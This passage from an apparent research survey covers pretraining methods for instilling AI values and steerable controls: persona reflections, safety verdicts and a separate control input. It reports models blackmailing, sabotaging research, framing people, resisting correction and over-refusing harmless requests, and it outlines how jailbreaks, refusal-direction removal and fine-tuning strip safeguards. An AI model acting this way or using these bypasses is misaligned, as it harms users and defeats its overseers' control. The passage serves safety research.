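The last step lets the model learn the original document as usual. The reflections totaled 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mixture.

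Writing the annotations took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the team's larger model. That ratio would be lower for a larger model, because annotating a given corpus takes the same amount of compute regardless of the size of the model being pretrained.

The classifier often overrated harm. When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 documents that had received the highest harm score, it rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. These errors do little damage when they only add an unnecessary reflection, but they matter more for the filtered model in the comparison, because they removed a lot of harmless text from its training data.

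The team trained five versions at two scales, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

| Version | Treatment of the corpus |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | No reflections |
| Filtered | No learning from documents that scored 3 or more |
| Early | Reflections throughout pretraining |
| Late | The same reflections, but only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Reflections throughout, then again in midtraining |

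All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 short conversations, 10% of them about safety. The model that had written the reflections also wrote the answers, following the same constitution. Each answer expressed the persona and began with the same assistant token as the reflections.

### Early reflections changed choices, late ones reduced jailbreaks

To test whether the models followed the constitution, the team wrote 678 questions with four options each. In one, a town wants more households to compost. The three wrong options use automatic enrolment, a gift that creates a sense of debt, and shame, while the correct one gives residents the facts and lets them decide. A second test used AIRiskDilemmas, a public set of two-choice moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should admit that it is an AI when this might make a user less willing to accept its help.

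At the larger scale, the model with early reflections chose the constitutional option 66.7% of the time, against 55.2% for the ordinary model. In the dilemmas, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often. Both versions with early reflections gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority, while the other three favoured learning and creativity.

The one worrying exception was in dilemmas about resisting human correction, where the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices. A constitution that improves behaviour on average can still fail to teach an AI to accept correction, so designers who care about this should measure it separately.

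The next table shows the advantage of early reflections, in percentage points, at each scale. The hard questions are questions from the constitution test that a small reference model usually got wrong.

| Test | Compared with | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices avoided | Late reflections | about 4 | 19 |
| Risky choices avoided | Ordinary model | about 2 | 18 |
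| Hard constitution questions | Late reflections | about 7 | 14 |
| Hard constitution questions | Ordinary model | about 6 | 18 |

Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. However, they tested only two scales, which can't establish a trend, and trained each version only once. The smaller models may also have been too weak for the tests. On the full constitution test, the small ordinary model scored 26%, when guessing would give 25%. The benefit may therefore have appeared once the models could understand the dilemmas, and it may not keep growing after that.

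Some of the advantage of early reflections may also come from differences in training conditions rather than from the early start. The late version learned its reflections while the learning rate was falling to zero, and the surrounding documents served only as context.

The pattern was different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On seven of the eight benchmarks, an attack counted as successful if any of five sampled answers complied. The eighth, PAIR, allowed up to 12 attempts. All three versions with reflections had a lower attack success rate than the ordinary and filtered models, and late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. The team suspects that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals the model learns in fine-tuning.

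Averaged over the five versions, the attacks in two benchmarks succeeded on under 1% of prompts, while PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the request, succeeded on 45%. Reflections helped most against the stronger attacks, except for PAIR.

The versions had broadly similar general capabilities, though those with late reflections did slightly worse at the larger scale. They also refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the safety gains did not come from refusing everything that sounded suspicious.

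### Fine-tuning has to bind the persona to the assistant

Before fine-tuning, the reflections seemed to have little effect. The 3-billion-parameter base model with early reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the ordinary one scored 49.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap on the dilemmas was also 2.8 points. After identical fine-tuning, the gaps grew to 11.5 points on the constitution test and 18.2 points on the dilemmas. A developer who compared only the base models would probably have given up on the method.

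Minder and colleagues call the missing step persona binding. To see what it requires, they fine-tuned the models on the same prompts but with the source datasets' original answers, which did not express the persona. The benefit of early reflections in the dilemmas then disappeared. For the version with both early and late reflections, the attack success rate was 39% with the original answers and 12% with answers that expressed the persona.

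This is the most direct evidence so far that a corpus and its post-training data need to match. The evidence is strongest for the dilemmas, where the matching answers helped the models with early reflections much more than they helped the ordinary model. The matching answers also made every version more resistant to jailbreaks. At the smaller scale, attack success across the five versions ranged from 35.1% to 43.7% with the original answers and from 13.9% to 19.4% with the matching ones. Most of that protection must have come from the fine-tuning data, since the ordinary model gained it too.

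The special token was less important, since fine-tuning with an ordinary assistant label instead made only a small difference. A developer who has to use another chat format can therefore probably still bind the persona, provided that the answers express it.

The team also tested whether the persona would keep values that fine-tuning never mentioned. For each of five articles, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited the article, then gave the model prompts where that article was relevant. The ordinary model never cited the missing article. The model with early reflections cited it at 21% of its usual rate on average, and cited four of the five at least once.

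Some of what the model learned in pretraining therefore carried over to the assistant, but about four-fifths of the citations disappeared. Citing an article is also easier than acting on it. A designer should include every important value in the fine-tuning data rather than rely on carry-over from the corpus.

The benefit in these experiments could come from shared values, shared writing style, or both, because the same generator wrote the reflections and the answers. A useful follow-up would have a different model write the answers from the same constitution. If the benefit remained, shared style would be a less likely explanation.

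### More safety examples and further training

Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of conversations fixed. Including any safety examples sharply reduced attack success, but raising their share beyond 5% brought only modest gains. The share had little effect on results in the constitution test or the dilemmas, where early reflections kept their advantage at every share tested. Adding more refusals is therefore a poor substitute for answers that express the intended values.

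The team then stress-tested the finished models by replacing the usual chat format with five plain question-and-answer examples and, in a separate test, by removing from the weights a direction associated with refusal. Both changes made every model vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most protection. On the constitution test and the dilemmas, the models with early reflections got worse but still did better than the other models.

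The researchers infer that values are more deeply embedded than refusals. The second test is weak evidence for this because it targets refusals directly, while in the value tests the model only chooses between written options. Changing the chat format is a fairer comparison because it doesn't target either behaviour.

Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples also made all the models more vulnerable to attack. The attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections offered no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. A company that does its own fine-tuning can easily take this precaution, but it can't make outsiders who fine-tune its released weights do the same.

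### What the reflections need to contain

At the smaller scale, the team changed one feature of the early reflections at a time. On the constitution test, third-person reflections and plain summaries did little better than no reflections, which supports the idea that the model has to learn a particular speaker's values. But the third-person documents in the previous section did improve some behaviour, so the first person isn't always necessary.

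Adding reflections to only the harmful documents, or only the harmless ones, worsened results on both the constitution test and jailbreaks. Reflections that explained a refusal led to fewer risky choices in the dilemmas but worse results on the other two measures. Placing every reflection at the end of its document clearly lowered the constitution score.

These rankings are provisional. At this scale, the main versions differed by only 11 points on the constitution test and hardly at all on the dilemmas, so a design that looked mediocre here might do better in a larger model.

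The researchers also compared their models with SafeLM, which by their count had trained on ten times as many tokens as the small models. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better but refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the variants with reflections. Much of SafeLM's caution came from its fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned its base model on their own answers, it refused 17.3% of harmless requests, and attacks succeeded more often.

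### Teaching a specification before the examples

A designer can also write documents that explain the rules the assistant should follow, then fine-tune on examples of it following them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) introduced a version of this that uses documents about a model spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Midtraining on these documents is meant to teach the model the reasons behind the later examples, so that it applies those reasons in situations the examples don't cover.

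Baines and colleagues credit that paper with first showing such generalisation, and they tested how far it goes. Their midtraining documents covered all seven clauses of a fictional charter for AI dispatchers, but the fine-tuning examples required only five of them. The models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. The table shows how often the models followed the other two clauses after midtraining on either 190 million tokens about the charter or unrelated text.

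| Model | Unrelated text | Documents about the charter |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents helped, but neither model reliably followed a rule that was missing from fine-tuning. Many of the documents also showed an AI applying the two clauses. When the team replaced those with the same amount of plain description, the gain shrank in both models. This is a problem for the more ambitious hope that the method will help with behaviour developers can't demonstrate.

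A second experiment, using an invented programming language called Python 4, had a worse result. The documents taught eight rules and the fine-tuning examples used four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the other four less often. The examples may have taught the models that Python 4 code normally doesn't follow those rules.

The formula for the persona selection model suggests why Baines and colleagues' contrary examples did so much damage despite making up only 2% of fine-tuning. Only those examples distinguished a fair dispatcher from a thrifty one, since the other 98% fitted both equally well. After that training, the model was also less likely to follow the charter when doing so cost more. A model fine-tuned only on the ambiguous examples did not show this effect.

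### Anthropic's constitution and the reasons behind good answers

Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution. As the previous section described, training on these documents together with stories reduced blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on conversations that had the same content. Models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up fewer facts about it. They suggest this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation might teach them that the assistant tends to invent answers about itself.

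Models that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions about values better and blackmailed less often, so they had done more than memorise the text. But their answers depended on whether a question asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. This difference remained when the fine-tuning data included answers written to fit the constitution. It also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so persona binding seems to be incomplete even in a commercial model.

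The team also compared fine-tuning datasets for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the model's average rate of misaligned actions on three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | — | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only answers without misbehaviour | 30 million | 15% |
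| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that showed only good actions made little difference, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. The advice data was the most efficient, although the user, not the AI, was in the difficult position. It also did best on a broader, automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

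The quality of the advice depended on the last step, in which Claude revised each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. This agrees with the result from Synthetic Persona Pretraining that answers need to express the values behind them as well as be acceptable.

Training on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate dropped to almost zero. But in situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic relied on the broader methods.

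### Safety verdicts at regular intervals

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues propose Safety Reflection Pretraining, which teaches the model to check its own text. They split each document into segments of roughly 100 words. After each segment, a small classifier added the verdict "Safe" or "Unsafe", along with the type of harm if there was one. An unsafe verdict came with an end-of-text token so that the model would learn to stop there.

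The fine-tuning data had the same format, with a verdict on the request at the start of each answer and another after every segment. This gives the model several chances to flag a problem. If an attacker forces an answer to begin with "Sure, here is", the model can still label the next segment unsafe and stop.

The team tested the method on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The model with verdicts, an ordinary model and SafeLM all refused nearly every direct harmful request. Under attacks that forced the start of the answer or searched for an effective prompt, the model with verdicts complied least often. It also resisted harmless and harmful fine-tuning better than the ordinary model.

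The experiment with invented drugs from the first section gives a clearer comparison with filtering and rewriting.

| Corpus | Attack success with a forced opening | Attack success after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful text rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | — |
| All dangerous outcomes removed | Near 0% | Near 0% | 53.9% |
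| Harmful text removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Rewriting did worse than removal here, although it was the most useful part of the SafeLM recipe. This is probably because the rewritten text still contained the fact of which drug caused which injury, which is all an attacker needs in this small world. Most of SafeLM's harmful pages contained attitudes and behaviour, which a rewrite can reframe.

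The verdicts also appeared in the fine-tuning data, so these results don't show how well the verdicts would work if they were only in the corpus. The researchers assume that attackers can send prompts and fine-tuning data but can't get the weights. Someone with the weights could block the "Unsafe" verdict, much as they could switch off SafeBeam.

The verdicts discourage harmful text, but they don't address whether an AI should report fabricated results or accept being replaced. A developer who mainly fears jailbreaks could choose verdicts, which need only a small classifier. The persona's first-person reflections are more relevant to decisions where no option is obviously unsafe.

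### The cost of fixing values early

A constitution in the pretraining corpus is hard to revise. If the developer changes an article after training, the most effective version of Synthetic Persona Pretraining needs new reflections and a new pretraining run. Leaving the old article out of fine-tuning might not be enough, because the model with early reflections still cited articles left out of fine-tuning about a fifth as often as before.

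The forum discussion *Alignment Pretraining Could Backfire* raises a more speculative danger. One participant, who calls the evidence weak, argues that if this kind of training accidentally produced paranoid personas, they would probably be more deeply implanted than anything ordinary post-training creates, and might lead to less visible failures. No experiment here tests the idea, but the method's main selling point is that the values it instills last, and accidentally instilled flaws could last for the same reason.

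A designer can limit this risk by putting only broad, stable values in the corpus, such as honesty and respect for people's choices. The designer can leave product rules and contested questions for midtraining or fine-tuning, where they are easier to change.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to current assistants. The largest model with a persona written into its corpus had 3 billion parameters, and its post-training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues don't know whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that the effects of documents about AI behaviour mostly faded during reinforcement learning, but those documents did not give the assistant its own persona, and the later training did not reinforce their message.

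Alignment training can also generalise poorly. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on dilemmas similar to those in their tests, the models misbehaved less on those tests but not on a broader automated assessment. If a single persona governed everything an assistant does, the improvement should have spread much further. Either post-training ties the model to the persona only in some contexts, or personas explain less of a model's behaviour than the theory suggests.

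The two explanations call for different remedies. If binding is incomplete, more varied fine-tuning should help, and some evidence supports this. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to their safety training, behaviour on the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though the tools had no use in the training tasks. If personas explain only part of the behaviour, better reflections in the corpus won't change the rest, and the developer will need separate training and monitoring for it.

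## Pretraining with a separate control input

A designer who tags a corpus has to pick the controllability targets, the properties the tags will control, before pretraining. Controlling any other property later means repeating the pretraining. This is a risk because nobody knows in advance every problem a model will have. If the corpus has tags only for toxicity and users then complain about flattery, the developer has no tag to control it with.

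The forum post *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* lists this among the drawbacks of tagging. It suggests testing new tags at low cost by fine-tuning, then adding the successful ones when the developer next pretrains a model to update its knowledge. This shortens the wait, but each model still responds only to the tags somebody thought of. A method that Anthropic described in July 2026 would let a developer switch on a model's knowledge of a subject such as advanced virology for vetted users only, but the developer also has to choose the subjects first.

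Castillo and colleagues instead give the model a general vocabulary of 844 controls, which a developer can combine after training to describe a new target. The controls enter through their own input, separate from the text. The team built two models this way, MANCELLE-3B and the smaller MANCELLE-400M. (The name comes from an early car with a steering wheel.)

### Turning text into control signals

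The controls come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features match something a person would recognise, such as text about electrical circuits. Castillo and colleagues took a published SAE with 65,536 features for Google's Gemma 3 4B model and used it to label a corpus of educational web pages:

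1. Cut each document into segments of 128 Gemma tokens.
2. Run each segment through Gemma by itself, and record the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the segment.
3. Drop features that are too rare, too common or hard to interpret, which leaves 16,261.
4. Group features with similar descriptions, then keep the groups that best cover the corpus with at most 100 active per segment. This leaves 844 units, which combine 7,208 features.
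5. For each segment, select around a dozen of the most active units as positive signals and a similar number of inactive ones as negative signals. The exact numbers vary at random, so the model doesn't come to depend on a fixed count.

Another language model judged which features were interpretable. When the team checked 150 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with about 80%.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs object to using SAE features as concepts. A feature may be statistically prominent without meaning anything to people, and features found in one model may not match the topics in another model's corpus. They built their own library of more than 33,000 named concepts from a sample of 6.6 million documents. The filtering and coverage steps for MANCELLE address part of this objection, but a unit can combine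 as many as 176 features, so some units must be very broad.

### An input that the text can't change

Ordinary models have no separate input for instructions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formalizes this problem. The model uses the same function to convert a developer's instructions and a user's text into vectors, and nothing in the vectors indicates which came from whom.

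MANCELLE uses an encoder network to read the control units and a decoder network to read and write the text. Every decoder layer can read the encoder's output, but nothing passes from the decoder back to the encoder. In terms of the source-mixture formula from the first section, the developer supplies the source f directly, so the model no longer has to infer it from the context.

Earlier work put concepts into pretraining without this separation. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025) describes a model that predicts SAE features from the text so far and mixes them into its own activations. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B passes its activations through a layer of named concepts just before the output. A developer can turn a concept up or down in that layer, but the model still computes the concepts from the text, so a prompt can affect them.

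For each token of segment j, MANCELLE's main loss is

−log p(token | earlier text, f₁, …, f_j)

where f_j is the signal for that segment. A second loss trains the decoder to predict which units will be active in the next segment. If b is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, and q is the predicted probability that it is active, the loss for that unit is

−[ b log q + (1 − b) log(1 − q) ]

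The total is the average text loss plus 0.1 times the average unit loss.

The model needs the second loss because the signal used in training comes from the segment it is about to predict. During generation, that segment doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts a signal from the text so far. To steer the model, a developer blends the predicted signal with one for the desired concept. At full strength, the developer's signal replaces the prediction.

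The separation is therefore complete only at full strength. An unsteered MANCELLE infers its signal from the text, so a hostile prompt can influence that signal indirectly.

A developer can make the signal for a concept in two ways. One is to average the unit activations over example texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. The other is to write a one-sentence description, which a small trained network converts into a signal. Simply matching the sentence to the units' descriptions gave signals almost unrelated to the example-based ones (a cosine similarity of 0.03). Training the network raised the similarity to 0.41.

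### Why the model learns to use the signal

A model has no reason to use an input that doesn't improve its predictions. Let C be the context, Y the next segment and F its signal. The lowest average loss per segment is H(Y | C) for a model that ignores the signal and H(Y | C, F) for one that uses it, where H is entropy, or average uncertainty. The difference is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

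This is the conditional mutual information, the amount of information the signal provides about the next segment beyond what the context provides. The model can gain that much only by relying on the signal.

If a document could continue in two equally likely ways, a signal that identifies the right one provides 1 bit of information. But when the context already makes one continuation 99% likely, the same signal provides only about 0.08 bits on average, so training does little to teach the model to use it.

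Castillo and colleagues therefore made the context less predictive by splicing documents. They cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so a page about pruning roses might turn into one about mortgages. At such a join, the positive units describe mortgages, and the negative ones come from the original page's continuation. The model can anticipate the change only from the signal.

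In a test with 400-million-parameter models, splicing increased steering at full strength by 12.2% without reducing fluency, and it had little effect on benchmark scores. It did not clearly improve resistance to adversarial prompts.

The signal doesn't make the model better at predicting text in normal use, because the model predicts the signal from the context and so it can't contain information the context lacks. The remaining benefit is that the decoder has learned to follow the signal, and a developer can make use of that.

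### Post-training that keeps the signal in use

The team adapted post-training to this design. They used only supervised fine-tuning, on 396 million tokens of ordinary conversations, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and spelling tasks, plus 140 million tokens of steered conversations. They extracted signals from all this data as they had in pretraining, but with segments of roughly two sentences so that the signal could change during a reply.

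For the steered conversations, GPT-4.1-mini wrote three replies to each of about 137,000 instructions, using a different random concept to shape each reply. The concept had to affect the reply from the first sentence without being named, and it couldn't change a correct answer. A check then removed the 12% of replies that contradicted an unsteered answer. The remaining conversations, about 361,000, made up 29% of the fine-tuning examples.

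These conversations serve the same purpose as splicing. The model can't predict a reply full of ecological comparisons from a question about clothes storage, so it has to get the theme from the signal. The team therefore turned off the unit-prediction loss for the first segment of each steered reply, where the model could only have learned noise.

They also chose which model would write the replies by its effect on the units. Replies from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, seemed just as clearly themed as those from GPT-4.1-mini. But when GPT-5.6 Luna answered one instruction with two different themes, the replies shared 28% of their 32 strongest features, compared with 18.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the older model's replies gave the training signal more variety.

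Later training data would presumably need control signals too. Fine-tuning MANCELLE on ordinary examples with the control input empty might teach it to work without the signal, much as post-training on untagged data can weaken the effect of "good" and "bad" tags.

### How strongly it steers

The team measured steering with *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark on which simple prompting beat steering vectors. A language model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how clearly it includes a concept, whether it addresses the instruction and how fluent it is. Unsteered replies score just under 0.3 for the concept, because some concepts come up anyway.

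In one test, MANCELLE-3B was asked why Kobe beef is expensive, with loans and mortgages as the concept. With the concept at full strength, the model still addressed the question, but very oddly, comparing the beef to a blue-chip stock "with favorable credit risk".

The closest baseline was Pythia-2.8B, an open model pretrained on 300 billion tokens. The team fine-tuned it on the ordinary conversations, then trained two more versions on the steered conversations, one with the concept in the prompt as an instruction and the other with it as a list of MANCELLE's units. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B are much stronger and were pretrained on over 10 trillion tokens each, compared with about 500 billion for MANCELLE-3B. The table gives average scores over 100 concepts, at the strength that maximised the concept score.

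| Model | Steering method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Signal from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B | Signal from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia | Steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia | LoRA fine-tuning for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, trained on steered data | Instruction in prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
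| Pythia, trained on steered data | List of units in prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

MANCELLE-3B could be steered about as strongly as the two prompted models, though its replies were much less fluent. Steering vectors could reach a high concept score on Pythia, but only by making the text incoherent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that better labels for SAE features make them much more useful as steering vectors, though not quite as good as prompting. Such features seem to work better for steering when they are supplied as an input during pretraining.

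The strongest result came from fine-tuning Pythia on the steered conversations and putting an ordinary instruction in the prompt. This method needs no special corpus or architecture. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the concept took the same form in training and testing. Even so, a developer who wants only strong steering should try this kind of fine-tuning first.

MANCELLE's strength setting is also hard to use for small adjustments, because almost all of the increase in concept score came in the top half of the scale. At the midpoint, the score was 0.37, barely above that of an unsteered reply. The 844 units could not describe every target equally well. Of 50 concepts in a later test, the example-based signal reached a concept score of at least 1 with acceptable fluency for only 37.

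The scores are approximate. Human raters gave exactly the same concept score as the automatic judge 60% of the time, which is similar to how often they agreed with each other (54%). For fluency, they matched the judge only 42% of the time.

### Resistance to adversarial prompts

The main argument for a separate control input is that the steering should hold when someone writes a prompt to undo it. The team attacked each method on 50 concepts, using prompts designed to remove the concept but keep the reply usable. The right-hand column gives the concept score after a stronger attack that uses the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights.

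| Model and method | Before attack | After adversarial prompts | Share kept | After gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 1.06 |
| MANCELLE-3B, signal from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 0.97 |
| Pythia trained on steered data, instruction | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 0.56 |
| Pythia trained on steered data, list of units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 0.44 |
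| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 0.41 |

Steering by prompting alone was fragile. Replies from Qwen and SmolLM3 were more fluent after the attack than before it, so the attack removed the steering without breaking the models.

Fine-tuning on the steered data closed most of the gap. Pythia with an instruction kept a smaller share of its score than MANCELLE-3B, but its final score was still higher, at 1.41 against 1.23. The advantage of the separate input became clear only under stronger attacks. A more persistent attacker, still limited to ordinary prompts, broke the steering on 21 of 47 concepts for that version of Pythia and 2 of 37 for MANCELLE-3B. Under the gradient attack, Pythia lost two-thirds of its concept score and MANCELLE-3B lost about a fifth.

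All the MANCELLE tests used full strength, where the prompt can't alter the signal for the reply. At lower strengths, part of the signal comes from the model's own prediction, and an attacker might be able to manipulate that part. Castillo and colleagues expect this to require access to the weights but did not test it.

The protection doesn't extend to changes made inside the model. When the gradient attack could also alter extra vectors that feed into 14 of the decoder's layers, MANCELLE-3B kept only 28% of its concept score. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations removed up to 39% of the score while leaving the text reasonably fluent, compared with 11% for prompted Qwen and 16% for prompted SmolLM3. Like SafeBeam, the method is best suited to a model that stays on the developer's servers, because anyone with the weights could make these changes or set the control input to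 something else.

### A controlled comparison at 400 million parameters

Pythia and MANCELLE-3B differ in pretraining data as well as design. To remove the difference in data, the team compared MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters and an earlier vocabulary of 2,074 units, with an ordinary decoder of 399 million parameters. Both were trained with the same recipe on the same documents, including the steered conversations.

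MANCELLE-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with prompting and 0.93 with LoRA, at slightly higher fluency. After four kinds of attack on the input, MANCELLE-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on the ordinary model scored above 0.83. The ordinary model kept a similar share of its score, but that score was much lower before the attacks.

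This is good evidence that the separate input makes a small model easier to steer. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because the ordinary model's training data apparently included the steered replies but not the concept that had shaped each one. The model could have learned from this data that replies sometimes have a random theme, but not how to follow a request for one. The experiment lacked a control with the same pretraining as the ordinary model and with the concepts in its fine-tuning prompts. At the larger scale, that kind of fine-tuning made Pythia the strongest model in the comparison.

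### The cost in capability

The next table shows benchmark results after fine-tuning. ChatCORE averages six tests after adjusting for guessing.

| Model | ChatCORE | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | 0.317 | 35.0% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.338 | 38.6% | 59.6% | 15.2% |
| MANCELLE-400M | 0.154 | 20.8% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary model, 399 million | 0.221 | 30.0% | 35.8% | 10.4% |
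| Ordinary model, 286 million | 0.213 | 29.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% |

Castillo and colleagues attribute the small loss at 3 billion parameters to repeated data. MANCELLE-3B was trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times because labelling and storing more would have cost too much.

Repetition can't explain the larger loss at 400 million parameters, since the ordinary models repeated the same data. The parameters used for the encoder can't explain it either, because the 286-million-parameter model has the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M and no encoder, yet it did better on all four measures in the table. Splicing is also an unlikely cause, given its small effect on benchmarks.

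Errors in the model's own predicted signals may be part of the reason. When the team gave MANCELLE-3B signals taken from the correct answers, its ChatCORE score rose from 0.317 to 0.349. An older version, whose fine-tuning data had no self-predicted signals, reached 0.630 with signals taken from the correct answers. These signals leak information about the answers, so the scores don't measure how much prediction errors lower performance. But they do show that the decoder's answers depend on its signals, so bad signals could make the model less capable even when nobody is steering it.

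### The cost of labelling

Labelling took only 5 to 10% of the compute budget for MANCELLE-3B because each labelled segment was used many times. The team estimates that labelling a corpus of the same total length without repetition would take about half as much compute as the pretraining.

As with the persona reflections in the previous section, the share should fall for larger models. With the same labels and number of tokens, it would be roughly 5% for a model ten times as large. A larger model doesn't reduce the storage needed, though. The compressed data for MANCELLE-3B took up 2.7 terabytes, and at that rate a corpus the size of Olmo 3 7B's would need about 300 terabytes.

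A smaller labelling model would also help. Madsen and colleagues trained one with a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens, divided into about 11 billion chunks. Their model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Labelling a large corpus with thousands of concepts is therefore practical, but Steerling-8B doesn't have MANCELLE's separate input, so it provides no evidence of how that input would affect a model with 8 billion parameters.

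### Steering towards a topic and holding a value

The concepts in these tests are mostly topics, such as rental services or database operations, and a reply gets full marks for clearly including one. But a reply can reflect a value without mentioning it. An honest answer about mortgages needn't mention honesty, and a model steered towards an "honesty" unit might just talk about honesty more. A value also has to affect only the decisions it is relevant to, whereas a steered concept appears whether or not it is relevant, as in the answer about Kobe beef.

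Another difficulty is that Gemma labeled each segment without seeing the rest of the document, so a signal can't record that a speaker is contradicting a promise from three paragraphs earlier. Many kinds of deception are visible only in that wider context. Labels made from whole documents could reflect that context, and Guide Labs' library at least has separate categories for tone, alignment and subject matter.

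A developer could try to steer a model away from bad behaviour by setting a unit for deception to negative. In the team's tests, reversing the signal for a concept suppressed it, but describing in words what to avoid moved the model towards the unwanted concept. A developer who typed "never deceives the user" could end up with more text about deception.

The results are relevant to jailbreaks, many of which work because the context outweighs the developer's instructions. MANCELLE-3B kept following a developer's setting under prompts written to override it. That robustness would be useful if a signal could represent a value well. But nothing in the channel favors good settings over harmful ones, so a harmful setting might be just as hard for a prompt to override.

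A better test would steer the model towards a behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty or refusing to help with fraud, and then measure its decisions under attack. It should also include the post-training that real assistants go through, such as preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, neither of which Castillo and colleagues tried. A reward for correct answers could teach the decoder to ignore any signal that makes its answers worse.

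## Preparing a corpus for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The most careful studies of how pretraining affects post-training measure skills and domain knowledge, such as mathematics, chemistry and chess. None measures values, so they can't show that a corpus would make an assistant more honest. They do show how pretraining data changes what post-training can achieve, and some of those findings may also apply to values.

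### Mixing the fine-tuning data into pretraining

A company with a small specialised dataset usually saves it for fine-tuning. Specialised pretraining also mixes the dataset into the pretraining corpus, as a small fraction δ of the tokens. If pretraining lasts T tokens and the dataset has D tokens, the model trains on the dataset Tδ/D times before fine-tuning begins.

The method was tested on one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 200 billion tokens, using three datasets of about 300 million tokens each. When a dataset made up 5% of the pretraining tokens, the model saw it about 33 times. Each model was then fine-tuned on the same dataset until its loss on held-out text stopped improving, and so was a model pretrained only on general text.

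| Dataset | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The small model did better on proofs than an ordinarily pretrained model three times its size. Accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music theory test, even though the reductions in loss look tiny.

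Including specialised text in pretraining seems to help by reducing overfitting. During pretraining, the surrounding general text makes the specialised text harder to memorise. Fine-tuning uses only the specialised text, and the loss on held-out examples starts to rise after about five passes. A model that has seen specialised text in pretraining needs less fine-tuning, so it loses less of its general knowledge. Mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning helped the music model pretrained only on general text, but it still did worse than the one whose pretraining included music data.

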